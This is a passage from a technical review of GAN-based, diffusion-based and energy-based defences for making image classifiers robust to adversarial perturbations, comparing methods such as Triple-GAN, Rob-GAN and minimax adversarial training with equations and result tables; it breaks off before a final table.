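The fairest comparison for GanDef is the same training on natural and PGD examples without the discriminator. Adding the discriminator raised accuracy under 20-step PGD by about two points and left clean accuracy almost unchanged. Dropping the natural images from training improved robustness more but lowered clean accuracy by about two points. Liu and colleagues also tried keeping the discriminator at test time to detect attacked inputs.

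*Your Classifier Can Do More* (2025) uses the classifier itself in place of a separate discriminator. It builds on energy-based models, in which the classifier also assigns each image an energy, which is low for likely images and high for unlikely ones. During training, the attack searches for adversarial examples with high energy, and the classifier learns to narrow the energy gap between them and clean images. Like Matyasko and Chau's critic, this method penalises the classifier when its adversarial examples look unlike real data.

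## How is the critic-based defence related to Triple-GAN?

Matyasko and Chau compare their defence with Triple-GAN in only a few sentences. Both methods have three components, and in the defence the attack takes the generator's place. They say the attack differs from Triple-GAN's generator in three ways: it also fools the classifier, it depends on the classifier's weights in a way that training exploits, and it is a fixed algorithm. They do not analyse the comparison further or run Triple-GAN in their experiments.

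The table compares the defence with the 2017 version of Triple-GAN.

| | Triple-GAN | Critic-based defence |
|---|---|---|
| Components | Generator, classifier, discriminator | Attack, classifier, critic |
| Parts with trained weights | All three | Classifier and critic |
| Starting point for an artificial image | Random noise and a chosen class | A natural image of another class |
| Source of false pairs | Generated images with the requested class; real images with the classifier's labels | Attacked images with the attack's target class |
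| What the discriminator receives | An image and a label | An image |
| How the label enters | As an input to every layer | By selecting one of the outputs |
| What learns from the discriminator's gradient | Generator and classifier | Classifier, through the attack |
| Labels needed | A few | One for every training image |
| Aim | Accuracy with few labels, and images of a chosen class | Robustness to attack |
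| Kept after training | Classifier and generator | Classifier |

### Three components, two players

Only the classifier and the critic learn in this defence, so it is closer to an ordinary GAN than its number of components suggests. In a GAN, the discriminator's gradient changes the generator's weights. The attack has no weights, so the critic's gradient passes through it and changes the classifier's weights instead. The classifier therefore also acts as the generator. *Towards deep neural networks robust to adversarial examples*, a dissertation that includes this defence, likewise describes the classifier as learning to fool the discriminator with its adversarial examples.

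One of the NIPS reviewers of Matyasko and Chau's paper interpreted the method as fitting the joint distribution of images and labels, as Triple-GAN does. In this interpretation, the supervised loss fits $p(y|x)$ through the classifier, and the critic's term fits $p(x|y)$ through the attack, which remaps real images of other classes. But Triple-GAN has a separate network for each conditional distribution, whereas the defence has to learn both with one set of weights. The reviewer added that fitting the joint distribution tends to help when data are scarce and to lower accuracy when they are plentiful. This may partly explain why the critic gave a higher clean error on MNIST than the other defences.

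The same reviewer asked whether the critic and the classifier could be a single network, the arrangement Triple-GAN was designed to avoid. The critic's training makes this unpromising. Its output for 7 is trained on natural 7s and on images attacked towards 7, but never on natural 3s. Early in training it will learn to reject 3s anyway, because images attacked towards 7 still look like 3s. As the classifier becomes robust, those examples disappear, and nothing else in the critic's loss trains that output to reject 3s.

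Triple-GAN's discriminator receives real images with wrong labels whenever the classifier makes a mistake. In the defence, only the supervised loss corrects mistakes on natural images, which is one reason the defence needs a fully labelled training set. Another is that the attack has to aim at a class other than the true one.

### What does it mean to fool the classifier?

No part of Triple-GAN is trained to make the classifier fail. The generator's loss depends only on the discriminator's score, and the classifier trains on generated images with the requested class as the label. Li and colleagues call the two networks' objectives compatible, because moving either network closer to the data should bring the other closer too.

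Other three-player designs train the generator either to help the classifier or to oppose it. SquidGAN, from *Three-Player Game Training Dynamics* (2022), rewards its generator when the classifier labels a generated image correctly. Vandenhende and colleagues do the opposite by placing a gradient reversal layer between the two networks. The layer flips the sign of the gradient during backpropagation, so the generator's update raises the same classification loss that the classifier's update lowers.

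The attack in the critic-based defence fits neither pattern. It searches for a misclassification, but the supervised loss covers only natural images, so the classifier is penalised only if the critic can tell the attacked image from a real image of the target class.

At the ideal solution, every image the attack produces really belongs to the class that the classifier assigns, so the attack no longer causes misclassification. The conflict is sharpest early in training, when a faint perturbation is enough to change the classifier's prediction. In PGD training the conflict never goes away, because the attacked image keeps its original label.

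Dai and colleagues' method, which is closer to Triple-GAN's original purpose, also has a generator that attacks the classifier. Li and colleagues describe this "bad" generator as attacking the decision boundary instead of matching the data. Its images should fall between the classes, whereas Matyasko and Chau's attacked images should lie well inside the target class.

### Does the equilibrium theorem carry over?

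At Triple-GAN's only equilibrium, the classifier's pairs and the generator's pairs both follow the data distribution. Matyasko and Chau do not claim a similar result for their defence. Most of the argument for Triple-GAN's result also applies to their defence, but the last step fails.

The first step is to find the best critic for a fixed classifier. Write $p_{\text{adv}}(x|k)$ for the distribution of images attacked towards class $k$. The calculation is the same as for an ordinary GAN and gives

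$$D_k^*(x)=\frac{p(x|k)}{p(x|k)+p_{\text{adv}}(x|k)}$$

The classifier's critic term is the average of $-\log D_k$ over attacked images. With the best critic, it becomes

$$\mathbb{E}_{x\sim p_{\text{adv}}(x|k)}\left[\log\left(1+\frac{p_{\text{adv}}(x|k)}{p(x|k)}\right)\right]$$

Its minimum is $\log 2$, which it reaches only when the two distributions are equal, by Jensen's inequality, because $t\log(1+t)$ is convex in the ratio $t$. The ideal is therefore still to match the attacked images to the real ones, as in Triple-GAN.

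In Triple-GAN, the supervised loss trains the classifier to match the data distribution. The generator can match it too, because in theory it can produce any distribution.

The defence has no such generator, so the classifier alone has to match the true probabilities and make the distribution of attacked images match the data. Once the supervised loss has set the classifier to the true probabilities, the attack on it and the distribution of attacked images are fixed too. If that distribution doesn't match the data, training has nothing left to adjust.

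This changes the role of the weight $\lambda$ on the critic's term. Li and colleagues prove that adding any further divergence between Triple-GAN's distributions does not change the equilibrium, because all the divergences reach zero together. If different classifiers minimise the two terms in the defence, the result is a compromise that depends on $\lambda$. Matyasko and Chau used validation data to set $\lambda$ to 0.5 for the fully connected network and 0.1 for LeNet-5. The dissertation leaves strong theoretical guarantees to future work.

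### An example in one dimension

A small example, which comes from neither paper, shows that the two conditions can conflict. Each input is a single number. Class A follows a normal distribution with mean $-2$ and variance 1, class B follows one with mean 2 and variance 1, and the two classes are equally common. The true log-odds of class B are therefore $4x$. The classifier uses this logit, which minimises its supervised loss, and the attack pushes inputs from class A towards class B.

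The target confidence is 0.9997, the classifier's confidence at $x=2$, the centre of class B. At $x=-2$, the log probability of class B is about $-8.0$ and its slope is about 4.0, so the first step has length 2.0 and ends just above zero. At $x=-1$, the log probability is $-4.02$ and the slope is 3.93, so the step has length 1.02 and ends at 0.023.

| Starting input | After 1 step | After 5 steps | After 10 steps |
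|---|---|---|---|
| −3 | 0.000 | 1.134 | 1.99 |
| −2 | 0.001 | 1.135 | 1.99 |
| −1 | 0.023 | 1.148 | 1.99 |
| 0 | 0.346 | 1.378 | 2.00 |

The attack brings inputs that start one unit apart almost together. Matyasko and Chau limited the attack to five steps in training. After five steps, the 97.7% of class A inputs that start below zero lie between 1.13 and 1.38. Only about 7.5% of class B lies in that range, so a critic could easily tell the two apart. Running the attack for longer makes this problem worse, because all the inputs then gather at 2.

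So this classifier's probabilities are exactly right, but it still fails the critic's test. Changing its weights would not help much, because any classifier whose confidence in B rises steadily from left to right sends all these inputs towards a single point. Triple-GAN's generator would not have this problem, because it only has to output $2+z$ for class B, where $z$ is normally distributed noise.

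The stopping rule causes this. Matyasko and Chau reason that an optimal and robust classifier should be as confident on attacked images as on natural ones, so they aim for the average confidence on natural images. This matches the average but not the variation around it. The cycle term penalises the merging of inputs, since an attack that takes $-1$ to 2 will bring it back to $-2$ instead of $-1$. But the term has a weight of only 0.01, and in this example no classifier of the kind just described could avoid the penalty.

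In their tests, Matyasko and Chau instead set the target to the classifier's confidence in the original image. That rule would work almost perfectly here. An input at $-1$ would go to 1 and an input at $-3$ to 3, so a search run to the end would turn class A into its mirror image, class B. The exceptions are the 2.3% of class A that start above zero, which the classifier already misclassifies.

In this version of the example, with a logit of $ax$, the attack sends each input to its mirror image for any positive slope $a$. The critic's term is therefore the same for every positive slope, and only the supervised loss picks out the correct slope of 4, much as it rules out the false solutions in Triple-GAN.

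However, this match depends on the classes being symmetric. If the classifier were typically more confident about A than about B, the attacked inputs would have A's higher confidence and would again differ from real examples of B. A trained generator could learn to correct this difference, whereas a fixed attack matches the real examples only if its rule happens to suit the data.

### What survives in higher dimensions

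Images can vary in many more directions, and the attack need not remove the variation in all of them. Suppose each input in the example has a second coordinate that follows the same normal distribution in both classes. The classifier doesn't use this coordinate, so the attack doesn't change it. The attacked inputs then still match class B in the second coordinate, while the first collapses as before.

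More generally, a search that runs to the end and finds the smallest perturbation puts every attacked image on the surface where the classifier's confidence equals the target. MNIST images have 784 dimensions and this surface has 783, so the attacked images could still differ in many ways. For example, they could keep the slant or thickness of the original digits. But they lack the natural variation in confidence. A critic could in principle detect this, but it is unknown whether Matyasko and Chau's critic, a network with two layers of 1,200 units, did so.

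The paper's human test can't show whether the attacked digits match the distribution of real ones, because workers judged them one at a time. A match also requires the attacked digits to be as varied as real ones, which the paper doesn't measure.

The choice of target classes also departs from joint matching. In the formula for the critic's loss, source images come from all the other classes, but in training the attack moves each image towards the class with the nearest decision boundary. If a class is seldom the nearest, its critic output has few attacked images to learn from, and those may come mainly from one or two similar classes. Triple-GAN's generator instead draws its labels at the frequencies found in the data.

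The critic-based defence and Triple-GAN both use a discriminator that compares image-label pairs and a supervised loss to keep the classifier accurate. Calling the attack a generator is mostly an analogy, because it produces the artificial images but lacks the ability to learn to match the data, which Triple-GAN's theorem relies on.

### Has anyone used Triple-GAN itself for robustness?

No published work appears to apply Triple-GAN to adversarial robustness. Its direct extensions address other problems. *Enhancing TripleGAN for Semi-Supervised Conditional Instance Synthesis and Classification* (Wu, Deng and colleagues, 2019) redesigns the training targets of the generator and classifier but keeps the original aim of learning from few labels. Triangle-GAN, which Li and colleagues describe as an extension of their first version of Triple-GAN, compares every pair of joint distributions and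 has uses such as translating images from one style to another.

*ABDGAN* is unrelated to Matyasko and Chau's defence, although its full title includes the phrase "critic-guided TripleGAN". It recovers sharp images of different moments from one blurred photograph. Applying Triple-GAN directly made training unstable, which the paper attributes to a lack of real images for intermediate moments and to differences between real and generated images.

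The most closely related method that does address robustness is Rob-GAN, which combines a GAN with attacks on the real images. Liu and Hsieh argue that the generator gives adversarial training more information about the distribution of images, while a robust discriminator speeds up GAN training and leads to a better generator. Unlike Triple-GAN, Rob-GAN includes an attacker and has no separate classifier. Its discriminator also classifies the images, using a modified version of an earlier loss for class-conditional GANs.

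No one seems to have measured the accuracy of a trained Triple-GAN classifier under PGD, which would be the simplest test of its robustness. There is little reason to expect high accuracy, because none of Triple-GAN's losses involves a worst-case perturbation. The closest is its penalty on inconsistent predictions, which uses only random noise.

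## What if the generator makes whole images that are hard to classify?

Vandenhende and colleagues trained a generator to make whole images that are hard to classify. It draws each image from random noise for a requested class, while a discriminator keeps the images realistic. The aim was to make the classifier more accurate when labelled images are scarce. Triple-GAN's generator, by contrast, is not trained to make the classifier fail, and a perturbation generator can only alter an existing image.

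### How the three networks train

Write $x_g$ for the image that the generator makes from noise and a requested label $y$. The generator minimises

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\log(1-D(x_g,y)) - \lambda\, L(\theta,x_g,y)\big]$$

The first term falls when the discriminator scores the image and label as a real pair. The second falls when the classifier's loss on the image rises.

Training starts from a conditional GAN, whose generator takes a class as input, that has already been trained on the same data. In each round, the discriminator first takes a step to separate real pairs from generated ones, and the generator then takes a step on the loss above. Finally, the classifier takes a step to lower its own loss on a mixture of real images, images from the current generator and images from the original pretrained generator. The images from the original generator are included so that the classifier doesn't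 forget examples that were hard early on.

The weight $\lambda$ grows during training but stays small, so that realism counts for more than difficulty. The published formula is $2w_c/(1+e^{-10p})-1$, where $p$ is the fraction of training completed and $w_c=0.1$. This is negative throughout training, which would reward easy images. Vandenhende and colleagues almost certainly meant $w_c\,\big(2/(1+e^{-10p})-1\big)$, which rises from 0 to nearly 0.1 by halfway through training.

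They first tried the game on points in a plane, with a linear classifier and two normally distributed classes of eight training points each. They trained a classifier on the 16 points, froze it, and used the generator to find points that were hard for that classifier. They then trained a new classifier with those points added, and judged from a plot that its boundary was better placed. In a second test, they made the two classes wide enough to overlap, and the generator moved its points into the overlap. Points there are hard to classify partly because either label could be right.

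The main test used simulated photographs of 14 kinds of traffic sign in clear weather, rain, snow and darkness. The training set had 100 images of each kind of sign in each condition. Many of these were successive frames of the same sign as a camera approached it, so the set had few different scenes.

| Classifier trained on | Test accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| Real images | 83.38 |
| Real images and conditional GAN images | 83.23 |
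| Real images and three-player images | 85.41 |
| Conditional GAN images only | 77.08 |
| Three-player images only | 79.83 |

Adding ordinary generated images did not improve accuracy, while adding hard ones raised it by about two points. Hard images also worked better than ordinary ones when the classifier had no real images. An auxiliary classifier GAN (AC-GAN), whose discriminator also predicts the class and whose generator is trained to make that prediction easy, reached only 79.23%. Vandenhende and colleagues give no error bars. They call the classifier trained with hard images more robust, but they mean its accuracy on ordinary test images, since they ran no attack.

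### When the generator draws the wrong class

PGD changes a photograph only slightly, so the result can keep the photograph's label, but an image generated from scratch has no original to take a label from. If the generator is given the label "stop sign" and produces a speed limit sign, the classifier will correctly classify it as a speed limit sign, and its loss on the label "stop sign" will be high. The generator is rewarded for that high loss, and the classifier then trains on a false label.

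Searching for hard images makes it much more common to get an image in which the generator drew the wrong class. Suppose the generator draws the wrong class 1% of the time and the classifier is wrong about 1% of images. Then about half of the images on which the classifier disagrees with the requested label are the generator's mistakes.

The discriminator should prevent this because, as in Triple-GAN, it evaluates the image and label together. How well it does so depends on $\lambda$. Suppose that 90% of real stop signs are clear and 10% are blurred, and that the classifier gives the right label a probability of 0.99 on clear signs but only 0.2 on blurred ones. Against the best discriminator and a fixed classifier, the best generator balances the two terms of its loss so that making either kind of image more often would not lower the loss. With $\lambda=0.1$, it generates blurred signs 13.5%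 of the time instead of 10%, which is the intended mild shift towards hard images that really exist.

However, this protection is limited, because the penalty for an unrealistic pair is at most 0.69. An image that the discriminator rates as certainly fake contributes $\log 1=0$ to the first term, and one that it rates as equally likely to be real or fake contributes $\log\tfrac12=-0.69$. With $\lambda=0.1$, the generator's gain from fooling the classifier outweighs this penalty once the classifier's loss exceeds 6.9, which happens when the classifier gives the requested label a probability below 0.1%. A confident classifier can easily give a probability that low when the image clearly shows a different sign. The limit comes from the published form of the loss. Many GANs train the generator on $-\log D$ instead, which has no upper bound and would penalise such pairs more heavily.

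Vandenhende and colleagues did not count how many of their generated signs belonged to the wrong class. The gain in accuracy suggests that the hard examples helped more than the false labels hurt, at least at this small value of $\lambda$.

### How often do the labels fail?

Song, Kushman and colleagues (2018), in *Constructing Unrestricted Adversarial Examples with Generative Models*, asked people to check the labels of their generated images, though they were attacking classifiers rather than training them. They define an unrestricted adversarial example as any image that a classifier labels differently from a person, whether or not it resembles an existing photograph. To find one, they fix a trained AC-GAN and search over its input noise to lower a loss with three parts. The first favors images that fool the target classifier, the second keeps the noise near a random starting point so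 that the results vary, and the third favors images that the AC-GAN's own classifier still assigns to the requested class.

Five workers labelled each image, and the majority decided. On ordinary MNIST digits, the majority label was correct 99.6% of the time. Song and colleagues then made 1,000 images per digit against each of two certified classifiers, which come with a proof that perturbations up to a given size can change at most a certain share of their answers. They used a separate classifier to help keep each image to the requested digit. People saw that digit in 86.6% of the images made against one certified classifier and 88.8% of those made against the other, and the rest were wrong or unreadable. When the requested digit was 1, people saw it in only 48.3% and 57.3% of the images.

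Used as an attack, the method fooled a PGD-trained MNIST network in 85.2% of attempts, counting only images that people gave the requested label. The best published perturbation attack on that network succeeded 10.4% of the time. Song and colleagues point out that this does not refute the certified defences, whose guarantees don't cover images generated from scratch.

Song and colleagues took the images that had fooled the PGD-trained network and that people had approved, and tested them on an ordinary network of the same architecture. It labelled 95.1% of them correctly, so most of these digits exposed weaknesses of one particular classifier rather than being hard in general. A generator in a three-player game would therefore have to keep finding new images as the classifier changed.

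*Robustness and Generalization via Generative Adversarial Training* (2021) reports that training on images from Song and colleagues' search lowered accuracy on clean images. False labels are a likely reason, although unfamiliar-looking images could have the same effect.

AT-GAN, which retrains a copy of a generator to fool a fixed classifier, protects the label differently. For the same noise and label, Wang, He and colleagues (2019), in *AT-GAN*, require the copy to produce nearly the same image as the original generator. Its loss is

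$$\alpha\,L_a + \beta\,\mathbb{E}\,\|G_{\text{orig}}(z,y)+\rho-G_{\text{attack}}(z,y)\|_2$$

where $L_a$ measures how far the classifier is from the attacker's target label and $\rho$ is a small random noise. The original generator's image thus plays the part of the natural photograph in PGD, and the distance plays the part of the budget. But nothing caps the distance, and the original generator may itself have drawn the wrong class.

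Once trained, the copy needs no search, so it makes 1,000 MNIST images in 0.2 seconds, compared with at least two and a half minutes for Song and colleagues' method. Its images caused errors between 90.0% and 99.7% of the time against four PGD-trained MNIST classifiers. Wang, He and colleagues did not have people label these images. They rely on sample pictures and on a two-dimensional map in which the generated digits form separate clusters, as real digits do. Some images may show a different digit from the one intended, so the success rates may include cases where the classifier was right.

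The paper also offers a proof that the attacking images follow nearly the same distribution as real ones, but the proof wrongly assumes that two generators producing nearly identical images must have nearly equal probability densities. For example, if each generator produces only one image, and the two images differ by one grey level in one pixel, the KL divergence between their distributions is infinite.

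### Rob-GAN separates supply from attack

Rob-GAN avoids most of the label problem by using separate parts to generate images and to make them hard to classify. The generator is trained to supply additional images that are easy to recognise, while PGD makes images harder by perturbing them within a fixed limit.

Liu and Hsieh started from a weakness of PGD training. When they used it to train a VGG-16 network on CIFAR-10 with a perturbation budget of 8/256, the network was far more accurate on attacked training images than on attacked test images. The slope of the loss with respect to the pixels settled at a low value around training images but kept growing around test images throughout training. The network had become insensitive to perturbations only near its training images. More training images would help, and a GAN can generate an unlimited number.

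The discriminator in Rob-GAN has two outputs, one for real or generated and one for the class. In the original AC-GAN, the discriminator also learns to assign every generated image to its requested class. Liu and Hsieh objected that early in training these images are bad, so the discriminator struggles to classify pictures that don't show anything. They therefore split the classification objective. Let $\mathcal{L}_S$ be the log-likelihood of telling real from generated, $\mathcal{L}_{C_1}$ that of the right class on real images and $\mathcal{L}_{C_2}$ that of the requested class on generated ones. Then

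$$\text{the discriminator maximises } \mathcal{L}_S+\mathcal{L}_{C_1}, \qquad \text{the generator maximises } \mathcal{L}_{C_2}-\mathcal{L}_S$$

During this stage, the class output is trained only on real images, so a generated image with a wrong label can't train it toward the wrong class. $\mathcal{L}_{C_2}$ has the opposite sign to the one in Vandenhende and colleagues' game, where the generator is rewarded for misclassification.

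Liu and Hsieh train the classifier on generated images in a second stage, which they call fine-tuning. They drop the task of telling real images from generated ones and train the class output on PGD-attacked images of both kinds. Some generated images can have false labels, but the generator's training did not reward it for producing them. Fine-tuning raised accuracy by a large margin on both datasets.

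On CIFAR-10, Liu and Hsieh report that a ResNet-18 reached 36.4% accuracy under a strong attack, compared with 29.6% for PGD training. At an attack budget of 0.04, the figures were 57.43% and 53.74%. Rob-GAN's pixels run from $-1$ to 1 instead of 0 to 1, so a budget of 0.04 is 0.02 on the usual scale, or about 5/255.

The other dataset contained 64 by 64 pixel images from 143 ImageNet classes. The last row of the table is the accuracy at the largest budget divided by the clean accuracy.

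| Budget (pixels from −1 to 1) | Budget (pixels from 0 to 1) | PGD training (%) | Rob-GAN (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 20.05 | 32.4 |
| 0.01 | 0.005 | 18.3 | 25.2 |
| 0.02 | 0.01 | 12.52 | 19.1 |
| 0.03 | 0.015 | 8.32 | 13.7 |
| Share of clean accuracy kept at 0.03 | | 41 | 42 |

Rob-GAN is more accurate at every attack budget, but the last row suggests that this is mainly because it is a better classifier in general. Both networks lose nearly three fifths of their accuracy at the largest budget, and Rob-GAN loses the larger share at the smallest. The extra images seem to have improved recognition in general, which also helped with attacked images. Liu and Hsieh tested only PGD attacks.

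*Improving Global Adversarial Robustness Generalization With Adversarially Trained GAN* (Wang, Jin and colleagues, 2021) builds on Rob-GAN's finding with a method called ATGAN. Its generator is trained to turn an attacked image into a clean one, which the classifier then labels. During training, PGD attacks the generator and classifier together as one network, which keeps the generator from merely masking the gradient that the attack uses. The paper reports better robustness than adversarial training on MNIST, SVHN and CIFAR-10.

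### Does a robust discriminator speed up a GAN?

Liu and Hsieh also claim a benefit in the other direction, that attacking the discriminator's inputs makes the GAN learn faster. Suppose that the discriminator currently rejects everything the generator makes. Let $L_D$ be the fastest rate at which the discriminator's output can change as an image changes, and $L_G$ the fastest rate at which the image can change as the generator's weights change. To fool the discriminator, the generator must then move its weights by at least about

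$$\|w^{t+1}-w^t\| \ge \frac{1}{L_D L_G}$$

A fragile discriminator has a large $L_D$, so a tiny change to an image may be enough to fool it. The generator can then win by adding a faint pattern instead of drawing better images, and the game takes longer because the discriminator has to learn to spot that pattern. A robust discriminator makes such patterns ineffective.

The idea is plausible, but the inequality doesn't prove it. The inequality bounds the smallest move that could succeed. The actual move depends on the learning rate and the gradient, and a steep discriminator also produces larger gradients.

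The experiments are better evidence. Liu and Hsieh trained GANs on the 143 classes with and without the attack, using both the original loss and the split loss. With the split loss, adding the attack made the Inception score rise much faster and end higher. The full method overtook SN-GAN, then a leading conditional GAN, within 25 epochs at 64 pixels and 50 epochs at 128 pixels. They reported a speed-up of three to seven times.

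But counting epochs leaves out the time spent on the attack. In Jiang and colleagues' timings of classifiers, PGD made each epoch about twelve times as long. The slowdown should be smaller in a GAN, because Rob-GAN attacks only the real images and the generator's updates need no attack, but it could still cancel much of a three- to sevenfold gain. The results therefore support faster learning per epoch and better final images more clearly than they support a saving in computing time.

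### Diffusion models take over the supply of images

Later work kept Rob-GAN's idea of training on attacked generated images but dropped the GAN and the joint training. In *Improving Robustness using Generated Data*, Gowal, Rebuffi and colleagues (2021) train a generative model and an ordinary, non-robust classifier on the original training set. They then generate many images, label them with the classifier, and run PGD training on a mixture of real and generated images. The generative model takes no class as input, so only the classifier can cause label errors.

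Gowal and colleagues set out conditions under which this should work for a classifier of unlimited capacity. The labelling classifier must be accurate on realistic images, and the generative model must have some chance of producing any realistic image. The generative model must also be unable to produce images that are adversarial to the labelling classifier, because that classifier would mislabel them. Vandenhende and colleagues train their generator to produce adversarial images, but the target is the classifier being trained.

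Generated images can improve robustness even if they don't look good. Gowal and colleagues fitted a multivariate normal distribution to the 5,000 CIFAR-10 training images of each class and drew a million blurry samples from the ten distributions. Robust accuracy rose by 0.93 points when these samples made up a fifth of the training mixture. Better images helped far more. Gowal and colleagues compared a diffusion model with two GANs, StyleGAN2 and BigGAN, and a variational autoencoder, and found that the diffusion model's samples covered the real data most closely. Training with the diffusion samples gave 66.10% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 8/255, compared with 57.14% for the best earlier model trained without extra real data.

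*Fixing Data Augmentation to Improve Adversarial Robustness* (2021) found a similar difference during training. PGD-trained networks tend to lose robust accuracy on test images late in training, which is the gap Liu and Hsieh had noticed. Of three generative models, only the diffusion model's samples prevented the decline.

*Better Diffusion Models Further Improve Adversarial Training* (Wang, Pang and colleagues, 2023) switched to a newer diffusion model with better image quality. This raised robust accuracy to 70.69% on CIFAR-10 and 42.67% on CIFAR-100, again without external images.

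Huang, Chen and Lin (2026) still start from this recipe in *Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training*, but add a second use for the diffusion model. As it removes noise from an image, the diffusion model computes internal features that describe the content. They train the classifier so that its features of an attacked image point in the same direction as the diffusion model's features of the original. The table gives accuracy under AutoAttack in per cent, at 8/255 for CIFAR-10 and 4/255 for ImageNet.

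| Data and classifier | Synthetic images | Without matching features | With matching features |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, wide ResNet (34 layers) | None | 55.27 | 57.71 |
| CIFAR-10, wide ResNet (28 layers) | 1 million | 63.35 | 64.09 |
| CIFAR-10, wide ResNet (28 layers) | 20 million | 67.31 | 67.86 |
| CIFAR-10, vision transformer | 50 million | 71.31 | 72.03 |
| ImageNet, ConvNeXt | None | 49.40 | 51.77 |
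| ImageNet, ConvNeXt | 4 million | 54.34 | 56.42 |

The CIFAR-10 rows differ in training length and network as well as in the number of images, so they don't isolate the effect of more images. The two ImageNet rows use the same network, and the synthetic images add about five points. Matching features helps in every row, but adds less than the synthetic images do.

Huang and colleagues note an earlier finding that diffusion images are easier to classify than real ones, and suggest that image quality may not be the main reason diffusion images help. If so, there is little need in adversarial training for a generator optimized to produce hard images. PGD already makes each image hard, and the training set lacks varied images with correct labels.

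### A classifier that makes its own images

Another line of work gets rid of the separate generator altogether. Grathwohl, Duvenaud and colleagues (2019), in *Your Classifier is Secretly an Energy Based Model*, start from a freedom that ordinary classifiers leave unused. A classifier computes a score $f(x)[y]$ for each class, and the class probabilities depend only on the differences between the scores. Scores of 2 and 0 give the first class a probability of 0.88, and so do scores of 7 and 5. Grathwohl and colleagues use the overall level of the scores to represent how likely the image itself is:

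$$p(x,y)=\frac{e^{f(x)[y]}}{Z}, \qquad p(x)=\frac{\sum_y e^{f(x)[y]}}{Z}$$

where $Z$ is a constant that makes the probabilities add up to one. Under this reading, an image with scores of 7 and 5 is $e^5\approx148$ times as likely as one with scores of 2 and 0. One network thus models the joint distribution of images and labels, for which Triple-GAN uses a separate classifier and generator.

Training maximises $\log p(y|x)+\log p(x)$. The first term is the usual classification loss with its sign reversed. No one can compute $Z$ for images, but estimating the gradient of $\log p(x)$ needs only samples. Following this gradient raises the probability of real images and lowers that of images drawn from the model. Sampling starts from an earlier sample or from noise and repeatedly moves the pixels towards higher probability, adding a little noise at each step. The procedure resembles PGD run in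 reverse and takes about 20 steps per update. *Joint Classification and Generation on Tabular Data* (2026) says that later versions either keep this loop or replace it with an adversarially trained generator, and that nearly all the work has been on images.

Grathwohl and colleagues reported that their model was more robust than an ordinarily trained classifier, but little of that robustness remains under a strong attack. *Your Classifier Can Do More* lists the model's CIFAR-10 accuracy as 92.90% on clean images and 4.28% under AutoAttack. Adversarially trained classifiers, by contrast, resist attack but usually generate poor images. *A Unified Contrastive Energy-based Model* (2022) offers a probabilistic explanation of why they can generate images at all.

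*Your Classifier Can Do More* trains one network for all three tasks by adding an adversarial term to the energy-based objective. On CIFAR-10, its best version reached 90.39% clean accuracy and 66.30% under AutoAttack, and it produced better images than Grathwohl and colleagues' model by the usual automatic measure. (The paper's introduction gives 68.76% for AutoAttack, but that is the accuracy under PGD.) A network of the same size reached 63.35% under AutoAttack when trained with a million diffusion images, and 67.31% with 20 million. The energy-based method took about 67 GPU-hours. The paper estimates from the time per batch that training with a million diffusion images takes about 1,438 GPU-hours.

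It is unclear how much of the robustness comes from modelling the images. In an ablation with a slightly weaker version, training with only the classification loss on attacked images gave 62.96% accuracy under AutoAttack before training collapsed at epoch 41. Adding both energy terms prevented the collapse and raised accuracy to 64.61%. The best of the nine competing adversarial training methods in the paper reached 55.52% on the same type of network, so most of the lead over those methods appeared before either energy term was added. The paper doesn't explain this lead.

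## Who moves first, and does the game have an equilibrium?

Once a classifier is in use, its weights stay fixed until someone retrains it. A white-box attacker can use those weights to compute a perturbation for each image. Game theorists call this a leader–follower, or Stackelberg, game, in which the classifier moves first and the attacker replies. Adversarial training follows the same order, because the maximum over attacks is inside the minimum over weights.

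Let $f(u,v)$ be the classifier's loss when it has weights $u$ and the attack has parameters $v$. The two orders of play have different values:

$$\max_v \min_u f(u,v) \;\le\; \min_u \max_v f(u,v)$$

The right-hand side, the minimax value, is the lowest loss the classifier can guarantee when the attacker moves second. The left-hand side, the maximin value, is the highest loss the attacker can guarantee when it moves first. The inequality holds because the player who moves second knows the other's choice. At a saddle point, neither player gains by changing its strategy alone, so the two values are equal and the order of moves doesn't matter. Because one player's loss is the other's gain, a saddle point is the same as a Nash equilibrium. The equilibrium is pure if neither player randomises and mixed if at least one does.

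Matching pennies shows how the values can differ. Each player shows heads or tails, and the defender loses 1 if the coins match and 0 otherwise. The defender always loses 1 when moving first and 0 when moving second, so the minimax value is 1 and the maximin value is 0. If each player instead tosses a fair coin, the expected loss is ½ whoever goes first, even if the opponent knows the odds but not the outcome.

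### Taking turns on MNIST

Hamm and Mehra (2017), in *Machine vs Machine*, tested a defender that responds only to the latest attack. They attacked an MNIST classifier with FGSM, retrained it on equal parts clean and attacked digits, attacked the new classifier, and repeated this for 80 rounds. The table gives error rates in per cent at a budget of 0.3, which is 0.15 on the usual 0-to-1 scale because their pixels run from $-1$ to 1. "Attack 2" means the examples computed against the classifier from round 1, and so on.

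| Classifier | Clean | Attack 1 | Attack 2 | Attack 80 | New attack on this classifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended | 2.6 | 98.3 | 56.6 | 8.7 | 98.3 |
| After 1 round | 1.0 | 1.5 | 89.2 | 8.0 | 89.2 |
| After 2 rounds | 1.0 | 84.1 | 1.7 | 5.8 | 76.4 |
| After 80 rounds | 0.7 | 35.2 | 11.7 | 2.1 | 4.3 |
| Alternating steps | 0.8 | 13.0 | 7.7 | 4.7 | 3.4 |
| Minimax method | 0.8 | 6.2 | 14.4 | 4.5 | 3.6 |

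One round of retraining nearly eliminated errors on the attack it used, but a new attack brought the error back to 89.2%. The second round fixed that but made the classifier vulnerable to the first attack again. After 80 rounds, the first attack still caused errors on more than a third of the digits.

The last two methods take one gradient step on the classifier after each new attack, instead of retraining it fully. The minimax method also penalises large loss gradients, so that each update allows for how the attack will change in response. Danskin's theorem would make this correction unnecessary if the attack were exactly optimal, but FGSM only approximates the best attack with a single step. By the worst column in each row, the minimax method beat plain alternating steps at three of the four budgets Hamm and Mehra tried. At a budget of 0.3 it did slightly worse (14.4% against 13.0%).

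The last three rows also show that old examples, computed for other classifiers, caused more errors than new ones computed from the classifier's own weights. A white-box attacker could have used the old examples too, so the low error under new attacks partly reflects gradient masking rather than robustness.

Hamm and Mehra confirmed the weakness by training a new attack network against each frozen classifier. The network has three hidden layers of 300 units and receives the image and its label. At the same budget, the classifier from round 80 misclassified 88.7% of digits and the minimax classifier misclassified 100%.

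They then put the attack network into the training game. The next table shows error rates in per cent. The budget was 0.3 for MNIST and 0.05 for CIFAR-10, where they also rescaled the pixels. For the FGSM-trained classifiers, the FGSM column shows the worst result from any round's attack.

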